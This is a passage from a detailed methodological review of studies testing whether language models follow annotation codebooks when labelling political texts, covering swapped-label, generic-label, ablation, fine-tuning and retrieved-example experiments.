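None of these scores reaches the target of 0.7. The highest, 0.65 on CCC, is probably less impressive than the 0.57 on BFRS, because about 64% of the CCC stories have the label PROTEST. With the Consortium's original codebook, neither model scored higher than it would have by answering PROTEST every time.

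Reformatting raised the CCC scores by 0.13 and 0.14 and Mistral-7B's BFRS score by 0.09. It barely changed Llama-8B's BFRS score and made no clear difference on the manifestos. Gains like these are worth taking, but they are not evidence that a model is following the codebook, because a person who had understood the original document would gain little from a new layout.

In the first version of the preprint, Halterman and Keith also gave the BFRS codebook to a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.74 against 0.54 for Mistral-7B. Running GPT-4o on the 4,495 reports cost about $60. They did not put it through the seven tests, so it may have followed the codebook more closely or just had a better grasp of what words like "assassination" and "terrorism" usually mean.

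### A rule about elephants

The three tests in stage 3 need human labels and come closest to measuring adherence. For Test V, Halterman and Keith added an absurd exclusion to the codebook: "This category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant." They also added a sentence to the news reports, "And we also support elephants." With and without each addition, there are four conditions. Take a report of a clash between two student groups, which BFRS classes as a riot:

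| | Ordinary codebook | Codebook with the elephant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary report | RIOT | RIOT |
| Report with the elephant sentence | RIOT | Any label except RIOT |

The model passes only if it is right in all four conditions, which rules out the easy ways of succeeding. A model that ignores the codebook gets three conditions right and fails the fourth. A model that changes its answer whenever elephants come up, whether or not there is a rule about them, also fails. Nothing in a model's training connects elephants with riots in Pakistan, so a model can produce the right pattern only by reading and applying the rule.

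Both models did poorly, which Halterman and Keith take as evidence that the models were not following the codebook's specific rules. But ordinary labelling mistakes also lower the combined score. Mistral-7B labelled only about 49% of the unaltered BFRS reports correctly, so even if it had followed the elephant rule perfectly, its combined score could not have been much above 49% on a similar sample. The paper therefore plots the score for unaltered reports and codebooks alongside the combined score, and comparing the two is more informative than looking at the combined score alone.

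The test is also rather strange, because a human coder might wonder whether a stray sentence about elephants at the end of a report on gunfire means that the report "discusses" elephants. Real exclusions, such as the one about the police, concern the event itself and are easier to understand. But they are also easier to guess, so a meaningless rule makes a cleaner test.

### Generic and swapped label names

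Test VI keeps the definitions but replaces the label names with placeholders such as LABEL_1, much as Fonseca and Cohen did with invented words. Test VII swaps the definitions between labels. If RIOT is given the definition of a drone assassination, for example, the model should label a drone strike RIOT.

Halterman and Keith scored Test VII by the definitions, so a model that relied entirely on the names would score nearly zero. Mohammadi and colleagues almost certainly did the reverse.

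Mistral-7B and Llama-8B both did worse than normal when the label names were generic or swapped. Halterman and Keith conclude that the models relied on the meaning of the label names, and they warn that a codebook far from everyday concepts may produce systematic errors that affect a study's findings.

That conclusion is probably right, but both tests have flaws. With placeholders, the model has to keep track of twelve arbitrary codes over a long prompt, and it may make mistakes because it confuses them. The BFRS entries also refer to one another by name. Under the entry for riots, clashes with the police belong in "Violent Political Demonstration", but no category has that name once it becomes LABEL_12. Anyone who repeats the test has to change these cross-references too. Swapping the names also brings back a problem from e-SNLI, because some definitions contain their own label names. Halterman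 and Keith did not give the altered codebooks to people, so there is no human score for comparison. People would surely make some mistakes if they had to write RIOT for a drone strike, although a careful coder who could consult the codebook should get most of the labels right.

Researchers could also use these tests before they have any human labels. They could have the model label the same texts twice, once with the real label names and once with placeholders, and count how often its answer changes. Frequent changes would suggest that the names matter more than they should, though they would not show which answer was right.

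### Removing the definitions

Halterman and Keith also removed parts of the BFRS codebook to test whether Mistral-7B was using it. The "output reminder" in the table is the closing instruction to write only the name of the best label.

| What the prompt contained | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.53 |
| Everything except the output reminder | 0.42 |
| Label names and definitions only | 0.20 |
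| Label names only | 0.29 |

Two intermediate prompts, with two and four components missing, scored 0.46 and 0.43.

In the last two rows, removing the definitions surprisingly raised the score from 0.20 to 0.29. Halterman and Keith suggest that the model may not have been fully adhering to the definitions. This does not mean that definitions do harm in a normal prompt, since both prompts also lacked the clarifications, the examples and the output reminder, and both scored far below the full codebook. The researchers tried six of the 64 possible combinations of the six components, and did not try the most obvious one, the full codebook without its definitions.

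Removing the reminder lowered the score by 0.11, even though the reminder contains no information about what belongs in any category. Some of the points a model gains or loses when its prompt changes therefore have nothing to do with understanding the categories.

Halterman and Keith reported quite different results in the first version of the preprint. Mistral-7B scored 0.51 on BFRS with only the label names and 0.54 with the full codebook, and removing the output reminder made no difference. The preprint used a slightly different average of F1, but this is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.51 and 0.29.

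The two results have opposite implications about whether the codebook is worth including. By the preprint's figures, about 1,600 words of definitions, rules and examples improved on a bare list of names by 0.03. By the journal's figures, the improvement was 0.24, part of which came from the reminder. The journal version is later and more careful, so its figures deserve more weight, but the argument should not rely heavily on a result that changed this much between versions. Tests V to VII are better evidence because they change what the codebook requires, not just how much of it the model sees.

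### What the errors looked like

Halterman and Keith also sampled and read 24 of Mistral-7B's answers from BFRS, 50 from CCC and 62 from the manifestos. Half of the BFRS answers used a valid label but got the meaning or the reasoning wrong. In a few cases the researchers disagreed with the reference label instead, most often in CCC (10% of the sample).

The clearest case of a broken rule comes from a South African manifesto that promised more financial support for university students from poor families. The reference label was EDUCATION_POSITIVE. Mistral-7B answered "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE", adding that the choice depended on the manifesto's focus. The codebook's entry for WELFARE_POSITIVE includes the sentence "This category excludes education" to settle such cases, but the model answered as if it were not there. Without a codebook, either label would be defensible, since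 help for poor families does sound like welfare.

Another error is harder to classify. Militants had fired on an army post in Pakistan after a Taliban deadline expired, and Mistral-7B labeled the event ATTACK_ON_STATE. BFRS reserves that label for attacks by the armed forces of another country. The model's explanation, which Halterman and Keith reproduce, repeated the first half of the definition, about attacks on Pakistani territory aimed at the state, but left out the second half. It even included the fact that the Taliban were not a state. The model had probably used at least part of the definition but had not applied the condition that ruled the label out.

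Halterman and Keith call these examples "lemon-picked" because they chose them for being bad. The scores for each category in the supplement suggest that the Taliban error was not isolated. ATTACK_ON_STATE had 192 true cases, with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.95, so Mistral-7B must have applied the label about 304 times and been wrong about 122 of those times.

The riot category is more surprising. The model's precision was 0.83, and it labelled only about 30 of the more than 4,000 reports that were not riots as riots. If it had applied the everyday meaning of "riot", we would expect it to have put many clashes with the police in this category. Its recall was 0.33, so it missed about 297 of the 443 true cases.

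Mistral-7B therefore seldom lost points by breaking the rule that introduced this codebook. The codebook may not be the reason, because VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION was an available label and is a natural name for a crowd fighting the police. BFRS also counts some events as riots that ordinary English does not, such as the attack over a land dispute. A model that relied on the everyday concept would miss these, which would fit the low recall. The category scores do not show which riots Mistral-7B missed, so this explanation is only plausible, but it suggests that a codebook's unexpected inclusions can cause as much trouble as its exclusions.

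Some errors came from simple word overlap between the text and a label. A news story described about three dozen people with signs outside a statehouse at "a rally" for the impeachment of Donald Trump. The event fitted the Consortium's definition of a demonstration, but Mistral-7B labelled it RALLY. Halterman and Keith also found word overlap behind some correct answers, such as PEACE for a sentence about "peaceful negotiations". These are weaker evidence of reliance on word overlap, since a model that applied the definitions would surely have given the same answer.

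### Fine-tuning on the codebook's own labels

In stage 4, Halterman and Keith fine-tuned the models on the human-labelled training texts. They used QLoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed by storing the model's weights at lower precision and training only a small set of additional weights, equal to roughly half a percent of the original number. Training Mistral-7B on BFRS took just under seven hours on one graphics card.

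| Dataset | Model | Zero-shot F1 | Fine-tuned F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFRS | Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| | Llama-8B | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| CCC | Mistral-7B | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| | Llama-8B | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Manifestos | Mistral-7B | 0.15 | 0.38 |

The gain on BFRS is large, and it took a small model well past the target of 0.7. For a researcher who needs BFRS labels for more Pakistani news reports, this may be all that matters. It does not show that the model had learned to follow the codebook, and the training objective makes clear why. In simplified form, training adjusts the weights θ to minimise

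L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | C, xᵢ; θ)

Here xᵢ is a news report, yᵢ is its reference label, and C is the codebook. The loss is small when the model gives the reference labels a high probability. C has no subscript because every training example for a dataset contains the same codebook. The model can therefore reduce the loss by learning which kinds of report go with which labels, as older classifiers do without a codebook, and training does not penalise it for ignoring C.

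Fine-tuning can teach a model things that the codebook leaves out. In the CCC data, Halterman and Keith noticed that coders seem to have preferred MARCH when an event was both a march and a rally, although the codebook does not clearly tell them to. A model can pick up this habit from thousands of labelled stories, which raises its accuracy in a way that careful reading of the codebook could not.

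If training had taught the models a general skill of following codebooks, they should also have improved on codebooks they had not seen. Halterman and Keith tested this in the first version of the preprint and found no benefit. Mistral-7B scored 0.54 on BFRS before any training and between 0.44 and 0.48 after training on CCC. Its CCC score stayed at 0.66 after training on BFRS. Even models trained on two or all three of the codebooks, including CCC, scored only 0.57 and 0.58 on CCC.

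Halterman and Keith interpret this as overfitting to the training codebooks. They still hope that training on dozens of codebooks would teach the general skill, and three are too few to rule that out. These results also don't prove that the model fine-tuned on BFRS ignored the BFRS codebook. Testing that would require reassigning the definitions after training and checking whether the model's labels changed accordingly, but Halterman and Keith ran their swapped-label test only on the models before fine-tuning.

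## A more detailed codebook for political events

A model that follows a codebook poorly might do better with a better codebook. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with a scheme for coding political events. They gave four models three prompts, ranging from a list of label names to detailed guidance with worked examples. They then adapted several of Halterman and Keith's tests to see whether the extra detail also made the models follow the codebook more faithfully.

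### What one actor does to another

The models had to label what one actor in a text (the source) did to another (the target). A sentence can therefore have two correct labels, depending on which actor is the source. If police arrest a crowd of demonstrators, the police are coercing the demonstrators, and the demonstrators may be protesting against the police.

The categories come from PLOVER, which the Open Event Data Alliance is developing to replace CAMEO. CAMEO has more than 200 detailed codes. PLOVER keeps only broad categories, in the hope that coders will agree more often. PLOVER now has 18 categories, but the test set uses 15, partly because the test set has a single YIELD category for concessions, which PLOVER splits into verbal and material.

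Hunger strikes show why the scheme is harder than it looks. CAMEO's chapter on protest, Parus Analytics' *14: Protest*, defines a hunger strike as refusing to eat until certain demands are met. In PLOVER, the label also depends on whether the strike has happened yet. Hu, Skorupa Parolin and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Codebook Knowledge with NLI and ChatGPT for Zero-Shot Political Relation Classification*, call this the mode of the event:

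| What the prisoners do | Label | Broad group |
|---|---|---|
| Announce a hunger strike | THREATEN | Verbal conflict |
| Carry it out | PROTEST | Material conflict |
| End it | YIELD | Material cooperation |
| Promise to end it | AGREE | Verbal cooperation |

An English speaker would associate all four with protest. Hu and colleagues, who built the test set, give a real example of two sentences that describe different events, though both contain the words "demonstrations" and "demanding political reforms". Indonesian students who said they would stage mass demonstrations were threatening President Suharto's government, while students who agreed to suspend the demonstrations were agreeing with it. PLOVER's codebook mentions modes but doesn't define them strictly, so Hu and colleagues had to work out the full set of rules themselves.

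### Names, short definitions and enriched guidance

The first prompt had only the text, the marked source and target, and the list of label names. The second added a short definition of each label and its broad group, with a general rule that material conflict takes priority over verbal conflict when both fit. The enriched prompt added worked examples, guidance on modes, and notes on categories that are easy to confuse. One of its boundary rules is that aid counts as AGREE when the source promises it, AID when the source delivers it, and SANCTION when the source halts it.

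The scores below are macro F1 over the 15 categories, on 1,033 test items.

| Model | Names only | Short definitions | Enriched guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 (9 billion parameters) | 0.520 | 0.636 | 0.718 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 0.504 | 0.579 | 0.610 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.409 | 0.555 | 0.617 |
| Llama-3.1 (8 billion) | 0.395 | 0.526 | 0.587 |
| Mean | 0.457 | 0.574 | 0.633 |

With only the label names, the models averaged 0.457, more than two-thirds of their best average. Guessing could not have come close to that, because no category has more than 12% of the items. Adding the definitions clearly raised the average, and it helped every model. The definitions also helped more than examples did, since a prompt with one labelled example per category and no definitions averaged only 0.490.

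This is decent evidence that the models used the codebook's text. A model given only the word YIELD is unlikely to choose it for the end of a hunger strike. On a second test set, where the only labels were cooperation and conflict, the means were 0.757, 0.782 and 0.794. The gains were probably smaller because those two words already contain most of the information a model needs to choose between them.

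The benefit of enrichment over short definitions is less certain than it appears in the table. He and colleagues also estimated margins of error by bootstrapping, which recalculates a difference on many random resamples of the test items. For the gain from short definitions, the margins excluded zero for all four models. For the further gain from enrichment, they excluded zero for Gemma2 and Qwen2.5 but included it for Mistral and Llama-3.1. The bootstrap differences also don't match the main scores. Enrichment raised Llama-3.1's score by 0.061 in the table above but lowered it by 0.009 in the bootstrap check. The two sets of figures probably come from different runs, but He and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

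More codebook text does not always help. He and colleagues also converted the CAMEO manual into a structured file with separate fields for definitions, clarifications, examples and rules, much like Halterman and Keith's format. The model scored 0.557 with this file, against 0.638 with the short definitions. They suspect that the file format made it harder for the model to produce a valid answer. The result is still surprising, because 335 of the test items are example sentences from the CAMEO codebook and PLOVER's own files, so the prompt may have contained some of the answers. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 also did worse with longer descriptions, although notes on confusable categories helped GPT-4.

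Among methods that need no labelled training examples for the task, the best score on this test set is 0.824. It belongs to Hu and colleagues' own system, which leaves the rules about modes to an ordinary program. It uses a language model with only 355 million parameters to judge whether a sentence entails simple statements. For the students who said they would demonstrate, the steps are:

1. The model scores 76 statements about past events, such as "the students launched protests against the government". The leading candidates are REQUEST and PROTEST.
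2. It then scores a future version, "the students threatened to launch protests". This one fits better, and the program's table assigns it to THREATEN.
3. The program drops REQUEST, because a rule gives protest priority over a mere request.

Changing the table changes the labels, so the system clearly depends on those rules. But someone has to write the statements and rules by hand for every new codebook.

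### Changes that accuracy does not show

He and colleagues next reversed the order of the entries. With the enriched codebook, the models changed 21.2% of their labels on average, but their accuracy rose only from 0.619 to 0.625.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 items at these average rates. It changes 212 labels, and it has 619 right before the reversal and 625 right after it. A changed label can go from right to wrong (a), from wrong to right (b), or from one wrong label to another (c), and therefore

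a + b + c = 212

b − a = 6

Many combinations satisfy both equations. For instance, 70 correct labels could have become wrong, 76 wrong labels could have become correct, and 66 could have changed from one wrong label to another. The number of correct labels lost could be as high as 103, with 109 gained, or as low as zero, with six gained and the other 206 changes between wrong labels. We cannot determine from the published averages which of these happened. In every case, though, about a fifth of the labels changed, and a researcher who compared only the two accuracy figures would think that the order made no difference.

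Some models give different answers when they receive the same prompt twice, so a label can change for reasons unrelated to the prompt. He and colleagues' results include a check on this. In one variant, a search program picked out the definitions and examples relevant to each text, so the order of the full codebook did not affect the prompt. No labels changed in that variant, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the 21.2%.

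Newer models are affected too, at least on simpler tasks. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale, then reversed the scale so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative". With random sampling turned off, between 8.5% and 19.5% of the ratings changed in meaning. This is a somewhat different test because it changes what each number means as well as the order of the list.

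Stable averages can also hide changes unrelated to order. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words in front of benchmark questions. On one multiple-choice test, GPT-5.5's overall accuracy rose by 0.3 percentage points, but it fell by an average of 10 points on the 10% of questions with the largest drops.

As with Halterman and Keith's models, sensitivity to order could come from texts that fit two categories about equally well. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports that when the options in a multiple-choice test are reordered, the answers that change are mostly those where the model had rated its top two options almost equally. Such near-ties should be common with PLOVER because its categories overlap in meaning. A careful human coder might also waver between REQUEST and PROTEST for students who march to demand reforms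 if the codebook had no rule for such cases.

The enriched codebook may have made the labels slightly more consistent. Fleiss' kappa across the original, reversed and shuffled orders was 0.782 with the enriched codebook and 0.743 with short definitions, though He and colleagues give no margins of error.

### Placeholders and swapped definitions

Enriching the codebook did not improve the scores on the other two tests, which replaced the label names with placeholders or attached the definitions to the wrong names. He and colleagues scored both tests against the altered codebook, so a model had to follow the definitions to do well.

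| Test | Short definitions | Enriched guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the ordinary codebook | 0.612 | 0.619 |
| Weighted F1 with generic labels | 0.566 | 0.519 |
| Weighted F1 with swapped labels | 0.105 | 0.081 |

He and colleagues describe the models as performing poorly on both tests. That seems too harsh for the generic labels, with which the models did nearly as well as they had with real names, especially when given the short definitions. The models could evidently work from definitions when the names were uninformative. On the choice between cooperation and conflict, the enriched prompt scored 0.865 with generic labels, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 0.841.

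The swapped-label scores are low. A model would have scored around 0.6 if it followed the swapped definitions as well as the ordinary ones, and close to zero if it ignored them. In one test item, the German chancellor Angela Merkel met the Turkish president Recep Tayyip Erdoğan for talks on migration. The correct label under the altered codebook was COOPERATE, but the model answered CONSULT, as it had before the swap. Taken at face value, the two tests repeat the pattern Fonseca and Cohen found in the largest models, which could use definitions under meaningless names but often kept to a familiar name when it conflicted with the definition.

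However, the cross-reference problem from the BFRS codebook may have affected these tests too, because PLOVER's rules often mention other categories. Under the enriched guidance, for example, promised cooperation is AGREE and halted aid is SANCTION. He and colleagues do not say whether they also changed the label names inside such rules. If they moved the definitions but left these rules unchanged, the codebook contradicted itself, and a model that answered AGREE was following one part of it.

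Leftover names would also make the comparison between the two prompts unreliable. The enriched prompt has more rules that name labels, so it would have had more opportunities to contradict itself. That alone could explain why it scored slightly lower on both tests. Its ordinary accuracy in these tests was also only 0.007 higher, so there was hardly any accuracy gain to compare with the change in adherence. The paper's main claim, that better codebooks raise accuracy without making models follow the rules more closely, may well be true, but these tests are weak evidence for it.

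He and colleagues expect that trained human coders could cope with swapped definitions, but no human coders took the tests. They also warn that larger models may behave differently from the four they used, which have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Old names left in the rules could not have affected the result on order, because reversing the entries keeps every name with its own definition. The swapped-label scores are harder to interpret. The models may have ignored the definitions or, if the old names stayed in the rules, followed the parts of a contradictory codebook that still matched the names. But models given the prompt with short definitions, which had fewer rules of this kind, still scored only 0.105, so leftover names are probably not the whole explanation.

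## Definitions reassigned to other labels, before and after fine-tuning

Halterman and Keith did not test whether their fine-tuned models' labels still depended on the codebook. Mishra and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University ran that test in November 2026. They took the same three datasets, moved every definition to a different label, and compared the models' answers before and after training.

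### Moving every definition

Suppose a codebook has J entries, each with a label name and a definition (including any clarifications and examples). The altered codebook is

D(π) = { (label π(j), definition j) : j = 1, …, J }, with π(j) ≠ j for every j

Here π is a permutation, so each definition gets one label and each label is used once. The condition on the right means no definition keeps its own label. This excludes partial swaps, in which one definition keeps its label. Mohammadi and colleagues included such swaps in their averages.

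Take a sentence from a Plaid Cymru manifesto: "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit." The human label is MARKET_REGULATION. If a rearrangement moves the definition of market regulation to EDUCATION_POSITIVE, there are four possible outcomes:

| Model's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|
| EDUCATION_POSITIVE | Definition (the answer follows the altered codebook) |
| MARKET_REGULATION | Original (the answer keeps the old label) |
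| Another valid label, such as ECONOMIC_GROWTH_POSITIVE | Other |
| No recognisable label | Invalid |

In a separate experiment with the ordinary codebook, Mistral-7B labelled this sentence ECONOMIC_GROWTH_POSITIVE. Mistakes like this usually count as Other, whether the model is following the definitions or the names. Neither of the first two outcomes can therefore get close to 100% for a model that makes many mistakes even with the ordinary codebook.

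### Mistral-7B rarely followed the moved definitions

Mishra and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on 1,000 texts from each dataset, with ten rearrangements of each codebook. For the manifestos, they used 49 labels. The last row of the table shows the score for picking labels at random.

| | CCC (8 labels) | BFRS (12 labels) | Manifestos (49 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | 10.75% | 12.87% | 3.24% |
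| Original | 55.80% | 20.93% | 30.25% |
| Other | 32.35% | 65.34% | 57.94% |
| Invalid | 1.10% | 0.86% | 8.57% |
| Random choice | 12.5% | 8.3% | 2.0% |

Mistral-7B followed the definitions about as often as it would have by choosing labels at random. Because the rate varied considerably between rearrangements and there were only ten of them, none of the three averages is clearly different from the random rate.

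Random choice is a slightly unfair comparison. A model that ignores the definitions still labels many texts correctly under the original codebook, and only its wrong answers can match the reassigned label. If the rearrangement is random, each wrong answer has a 1 in J − 1 chance of matching. On CCC, 43.1% of answers were valid but differed from the original label, so 43.1 / 7 ≈ 6.2% of all answers should match by chance. The same calculation gives 7.1% for BFRS and 1.3% for the manifestos. Mistral-7B's actual rates were roughly twice as high, so the definitions probably influenced its choices slightly.

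With the ordinary codebook, Mistral-7B's F1 on BFRS was about 0.55, so if it had ignored the definitions completely, it would have kept giving the original label to roughly half of the reports. It did so for only 21%. The altered codebook therefore changed many of its answers, but mostly without getting it to apply the new definitions correctly.

The codebook itself may have caused some of the confusion. Mishra and colleagues changed each entry's label but not its text, so phrases such as "A riot is" remained under the new labels. In a revised version of their paper, He and colleagues confirm that their swapped prompts had the same fault. They accept that their results cannot separate the effect of familiar names from the effect of contradictory instructions.

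A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did somewhat better. On 200 texts per dataset and a single rearrangement, it followed the definitions in 24.5% of cases on both CCC and BFRS, and kept the original label in 57.0% and 45.0%, respectively. On the manifestos, it never followed the definitions, and it kept the original label in 49.5% of cases. Its F1 on the manifestos with the definitions in their original places was also about 0.50, so moving all 49 seems to have made almost no difference. Size doesn't fully explain the results, since the much smaller Llama-3-8B followed the definitions in 28.0% of cases on CCC.

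### What fine-tuning changed

Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each dataset's human-labelled texts and repeated the test with the same texts and rearrangements. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Dataset | Change in Definition | Change in Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | CCC | −3.92 | +10.81 |
| | BFRS | −0.18 | +29.44 |
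| | Manifestos | −0.12 | +7.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CCC | −2.97 | +9.93 |
| | BFRS | +1.15 | +18.96 |
| | Manifestos | +1.96 | +4.63 |

After fine-tuning, agreement with the original labels rose in every row and in all 60 comparisons for individual rearrangements. Adherence fell on CCC for both models and showed no clear change in three other cases. It rose reliably only for Llama on the manifestos, by two points, which was less than half the rise in Llama's agreement with the original labels. F1 with the ordinary codebook improved in all six cases.

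We should expect this, because training with the same codebook in every prompt does not penalise a model for ignoring it. A model that looks up the definition of a riot has no advantage over one that has memorised which reports are called riots, unless the definitions vary and the correct labels vary with them. Memorising is probably also easier, since the model starts out with a fair idea of what a riot is.

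If a project later narrows its definition of a riot, a fine-tuned model may well keep applying the old one. Mishra and colleagues' experiment does not test this directly because it moves whole definitions between labels without changing the categories' boundaries.

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) reports a rough parallel in content moderation. The researchers gave models a list of rules and some content that broke one of them, then deleted that rule, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to moderate content against written policies, correctly changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. The general-purpose Qwen3-4B did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. Because this compares different models rather than one model before and after training, it is weaker evidence about fine-tuning than Mishra and colleagues' results.

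### Retrieved examples do much of the work

Researchers can also improve accuracy without changing the model's weights, by adding labelled examples to the prompt. Mishra and colleagues used a search program to find the training texts most similar to the one being labelled. They supplied 8 of these for each manifesto sentence, 10 for each CCC story and 20 for each BFRS report. For comparison, they also gave each text the most common label among its retrieved examples, without using a language model.

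The table shows weighted F1 on the test texts, with Mistral-7B first and Llama-3.3-70B second.

| Prompt | Manifestos | CCC | BFRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label names only | 0.394 / 0.443 | 0.665 / 0.664 | 0.449 / 0.591 |
| Codebook only | 0.404 / 0.485 | 0.658 / 0.652 | 0.548 / 0.704 |
| Examples only | 0.555 / 0.610 | 0.710 / 0.685 | 0.778 / 0.805 |
| Codebook and examples | 0.551 / 0.570 | 0.677 / 0.639 | 0.774 / 0.806 |
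| Vote among the examples | 0.515 | 0.649 | 0.760 |

In the first two rows, the BFRS codebook raised Mistral-7B's score by about 0.10 over label names alone, which is between the gains of 0.03 and 0.24 reported in the two versions of Halterman and Keith's paper. On CCC, the codebook made no detectable difference to either model.

Examples helped much more than the codebook, at least on the manifestos and BFRS. Once the prompt contained examples, adding the codebook helped very little, and it made Llama-3.3-70B significantly worse on the manifestos and CCC. Random examples did worse than examples similar to the text being labeled in every comparison. Taking two examples from every category was usually worse too, even though this meant 98 examples instead of 8 for the manifestos.

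For Mistral-7B, the vote among neighbouring labels recovers most of the benefit of examples. On the manifestos, examples raised the model's score from 0.404 to 0.551, and the vote scored 0.515, recovering about 75% of that gain. Mishra and colleagues report figures between 74% and 93% for Mistral-7B across the manifestos and BFRS, leaving out CCC because the gain there was too small for a stable ratio. The same calculation on Llama-3.3-70B's test scores gives about 35% on the manifestos and 55% on BFRS, partly because the larger model already did better with the codebook. The paper's claim that neighbouring labels explain most of the gain is therefore much better supported for the smaller model.

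A good score for the vote also doesn't prove that the language model works in a similar way. When all the retrieved BFRS examples had the same label, the vote and Llama-3.3-70B were both right about 97% of the time. In the quarter of reports where the two leading labels were closest, the model was right 63% of the time and the vote 49%.

The Plaid Cymru sentence was one of these harder cases. Its eight examples had six different labels. Mistral-7B answered ECONOMIC_GROWTH_POSITIVE, the label of the most similar example, while the vote would have chosen EQUALITY_POSITIVE. Both are wrong. The correct label was MARKET_REGULATION, and the prompt contained its definition and an example with that label.

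### Changing the labels on the examples

To test whether the labels on examples can override the definitions, Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of one pair of labels in each dataset: PROTEST and RALLY in CCC, ASSASSINATION and TERRORISM in BFRS, and the labels for favouring welfare and environmentalism in the manifestos. They then added examples with either their original labels or labels changed to match the swap. The scores are again weighted F1 for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, measured against whichever codebook was in the prompt.

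| Definitions | Examples | Manifestos | CCC | BFRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original labels | 0.551 / 0.570 | 0.677 / 0.639 | 0.774 / 0.806 |
| Swapped | None | 0.325 / 0.420 | 0.349 / 0.470 | 0.245 / 0.562 |
| Swapped | Original labels | 0.415 / 0.433 | 0.221 / 0.279 | 0.370 / 0.392 |
| Swapped | New labels | 0.529 / 0.563 | 0.567 / 0.597 | 0.739 / 0.793 |

The manifesto scores are the least informative, because the swapped pair covers only about 18% of the sentences. In CCC, the pair covers about 87% of the stories, and relabelling the examples raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.221 to 0.567. The difference was larger when Mishra and colleagues reassigned every definition instead of just two. Mistral-7B scored between 0.02 and 0.03 with the original examples, and between 0.49 and 0.70 with relabelled ones.

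Mishra and colleagues describe this as greater adherence to the new mapping, which is true of the answers. But it is weak evidence that the model was using the definitions, because the new labels on the examples contain the same information. The simple vote, which uses no definitions, still scores 0.649 on CCC when we relabel its examples to match the swap, which is higher than Mistral-7B's 0.567.

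Without examples, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.562 on the BFRS reports. The two labels whose definitions were swapped cover about half of those reports, so a model that ignored the swap could hardly have scored above 0.5, even if it labelled every other report correctly. Llama must therefore have followed the swapped definitions fairly often. Adding examples with the old labels lowered its score to 0.392.

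Mishra and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the original definitions and relabelling the examples. On CCC, the relabelled examples alone made Llama-3.3-70B change 69% of its PROTEST and RALLY answers to the other label. Adding the original codebook reduced this to 20%. On BFRS, the codebook reduced it only from 89% to 79%. The prompt with the codebook also listed all the valid labels, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction came from the definitions.

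These results are closer to Wei and colleagues' finding that consistently reversed labels can redirect a model than to Min and colleagues' finding that random labels do little harm. They also conflict with *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, which reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for small models shown reversed labels. That rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its reversal, and no answer can match both. The paper's more useful figure is that about half of the answers on sentiment tasks matched the reversed labels.

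### Is it reasonable to ignore a swapped definition?

Someone who found the definition of a riot under the heading ASSASSINATION would probably assume it was a misprint and use the ordinary meaning of both words. Doing so would count as a failure on a swapped-label test.

In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that described a NAND gate, a standard component of digital circuits, as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. That is how an AND gate works. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the description and used the standard behaviour, while ChatGPT-5.2 Pro accepted it. Claude's answer is wrong if the prompt's definition should override the standard one, but many engineers would have done the same. Elsewhere in the test, Claude accepted an unusual definition of an operator that ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro ignored. All three models answered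 most of the redefinition questions correctly, though the reported percentages imply that there were only seven.

Mishra and colleagues reply that their rearrangements are diagnostic and are not proposed as real codebooks. The test sets a label's usual meaning against the definition reassigned to it, to see which one the model's answers follow. This is a fair defence of the method, but it does not show that keeping the original label is a mistake.

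Most of Mistral-7B's answers on BFRS matched neither the original codebook nor the altered one. If the model had treated the reassigned definitions as misprints and corrected them, it would have kept the original labels at about its usual rate. Llama-3.3-70B's answers on the manifestos look much more like silent correction, since they were about as accurate by the original codebook as when the definitions were unaltered.

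Leftover names could also give a model a legitimate reason to doubt the new mapping. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B to treat one word as if it meant another, such as "letter" to mean "mouse". Across 870 word pairs, this raised the average probability of the redefined word ("letter") in places where the other word ("mouse") would normally fit from 0% to 59%. But adding a single ordinary sentence about a mouse after the instruction made "mouse" the preferred answer again. A rearranged codebook that still uses the old names in its definitions, as in "A riot is", contains many such sentences. Goworek and Dubossarsky point out that people also interpret instructions in light of what follows, although the study did not test people.

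Generic labels avoid most of this difficulty, because a name like LABEL_7 has no ordinary meaning for a definition to contradict. In He and colleagues' tests, models did far better with generic labels than with swapped ones. They must have relied mostly on the definitions, because with generic labels every prompt that contained definitions scored at least 0.52, while one with labelled examples and no definitions scored 0.15.

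Tai and Li hid the label names from Llama-3.3-70B in a task with four categories, including claiming credit and shifting blame. The model reached a macro F1 of 0.722, and revising the definitions raised this to 0.756. Since the names were hidden, the improvement must have come from the wording of the definitions. However, the improvement was small, measured on only 172 development texts, and the margin of error for the change in each category reached zero.

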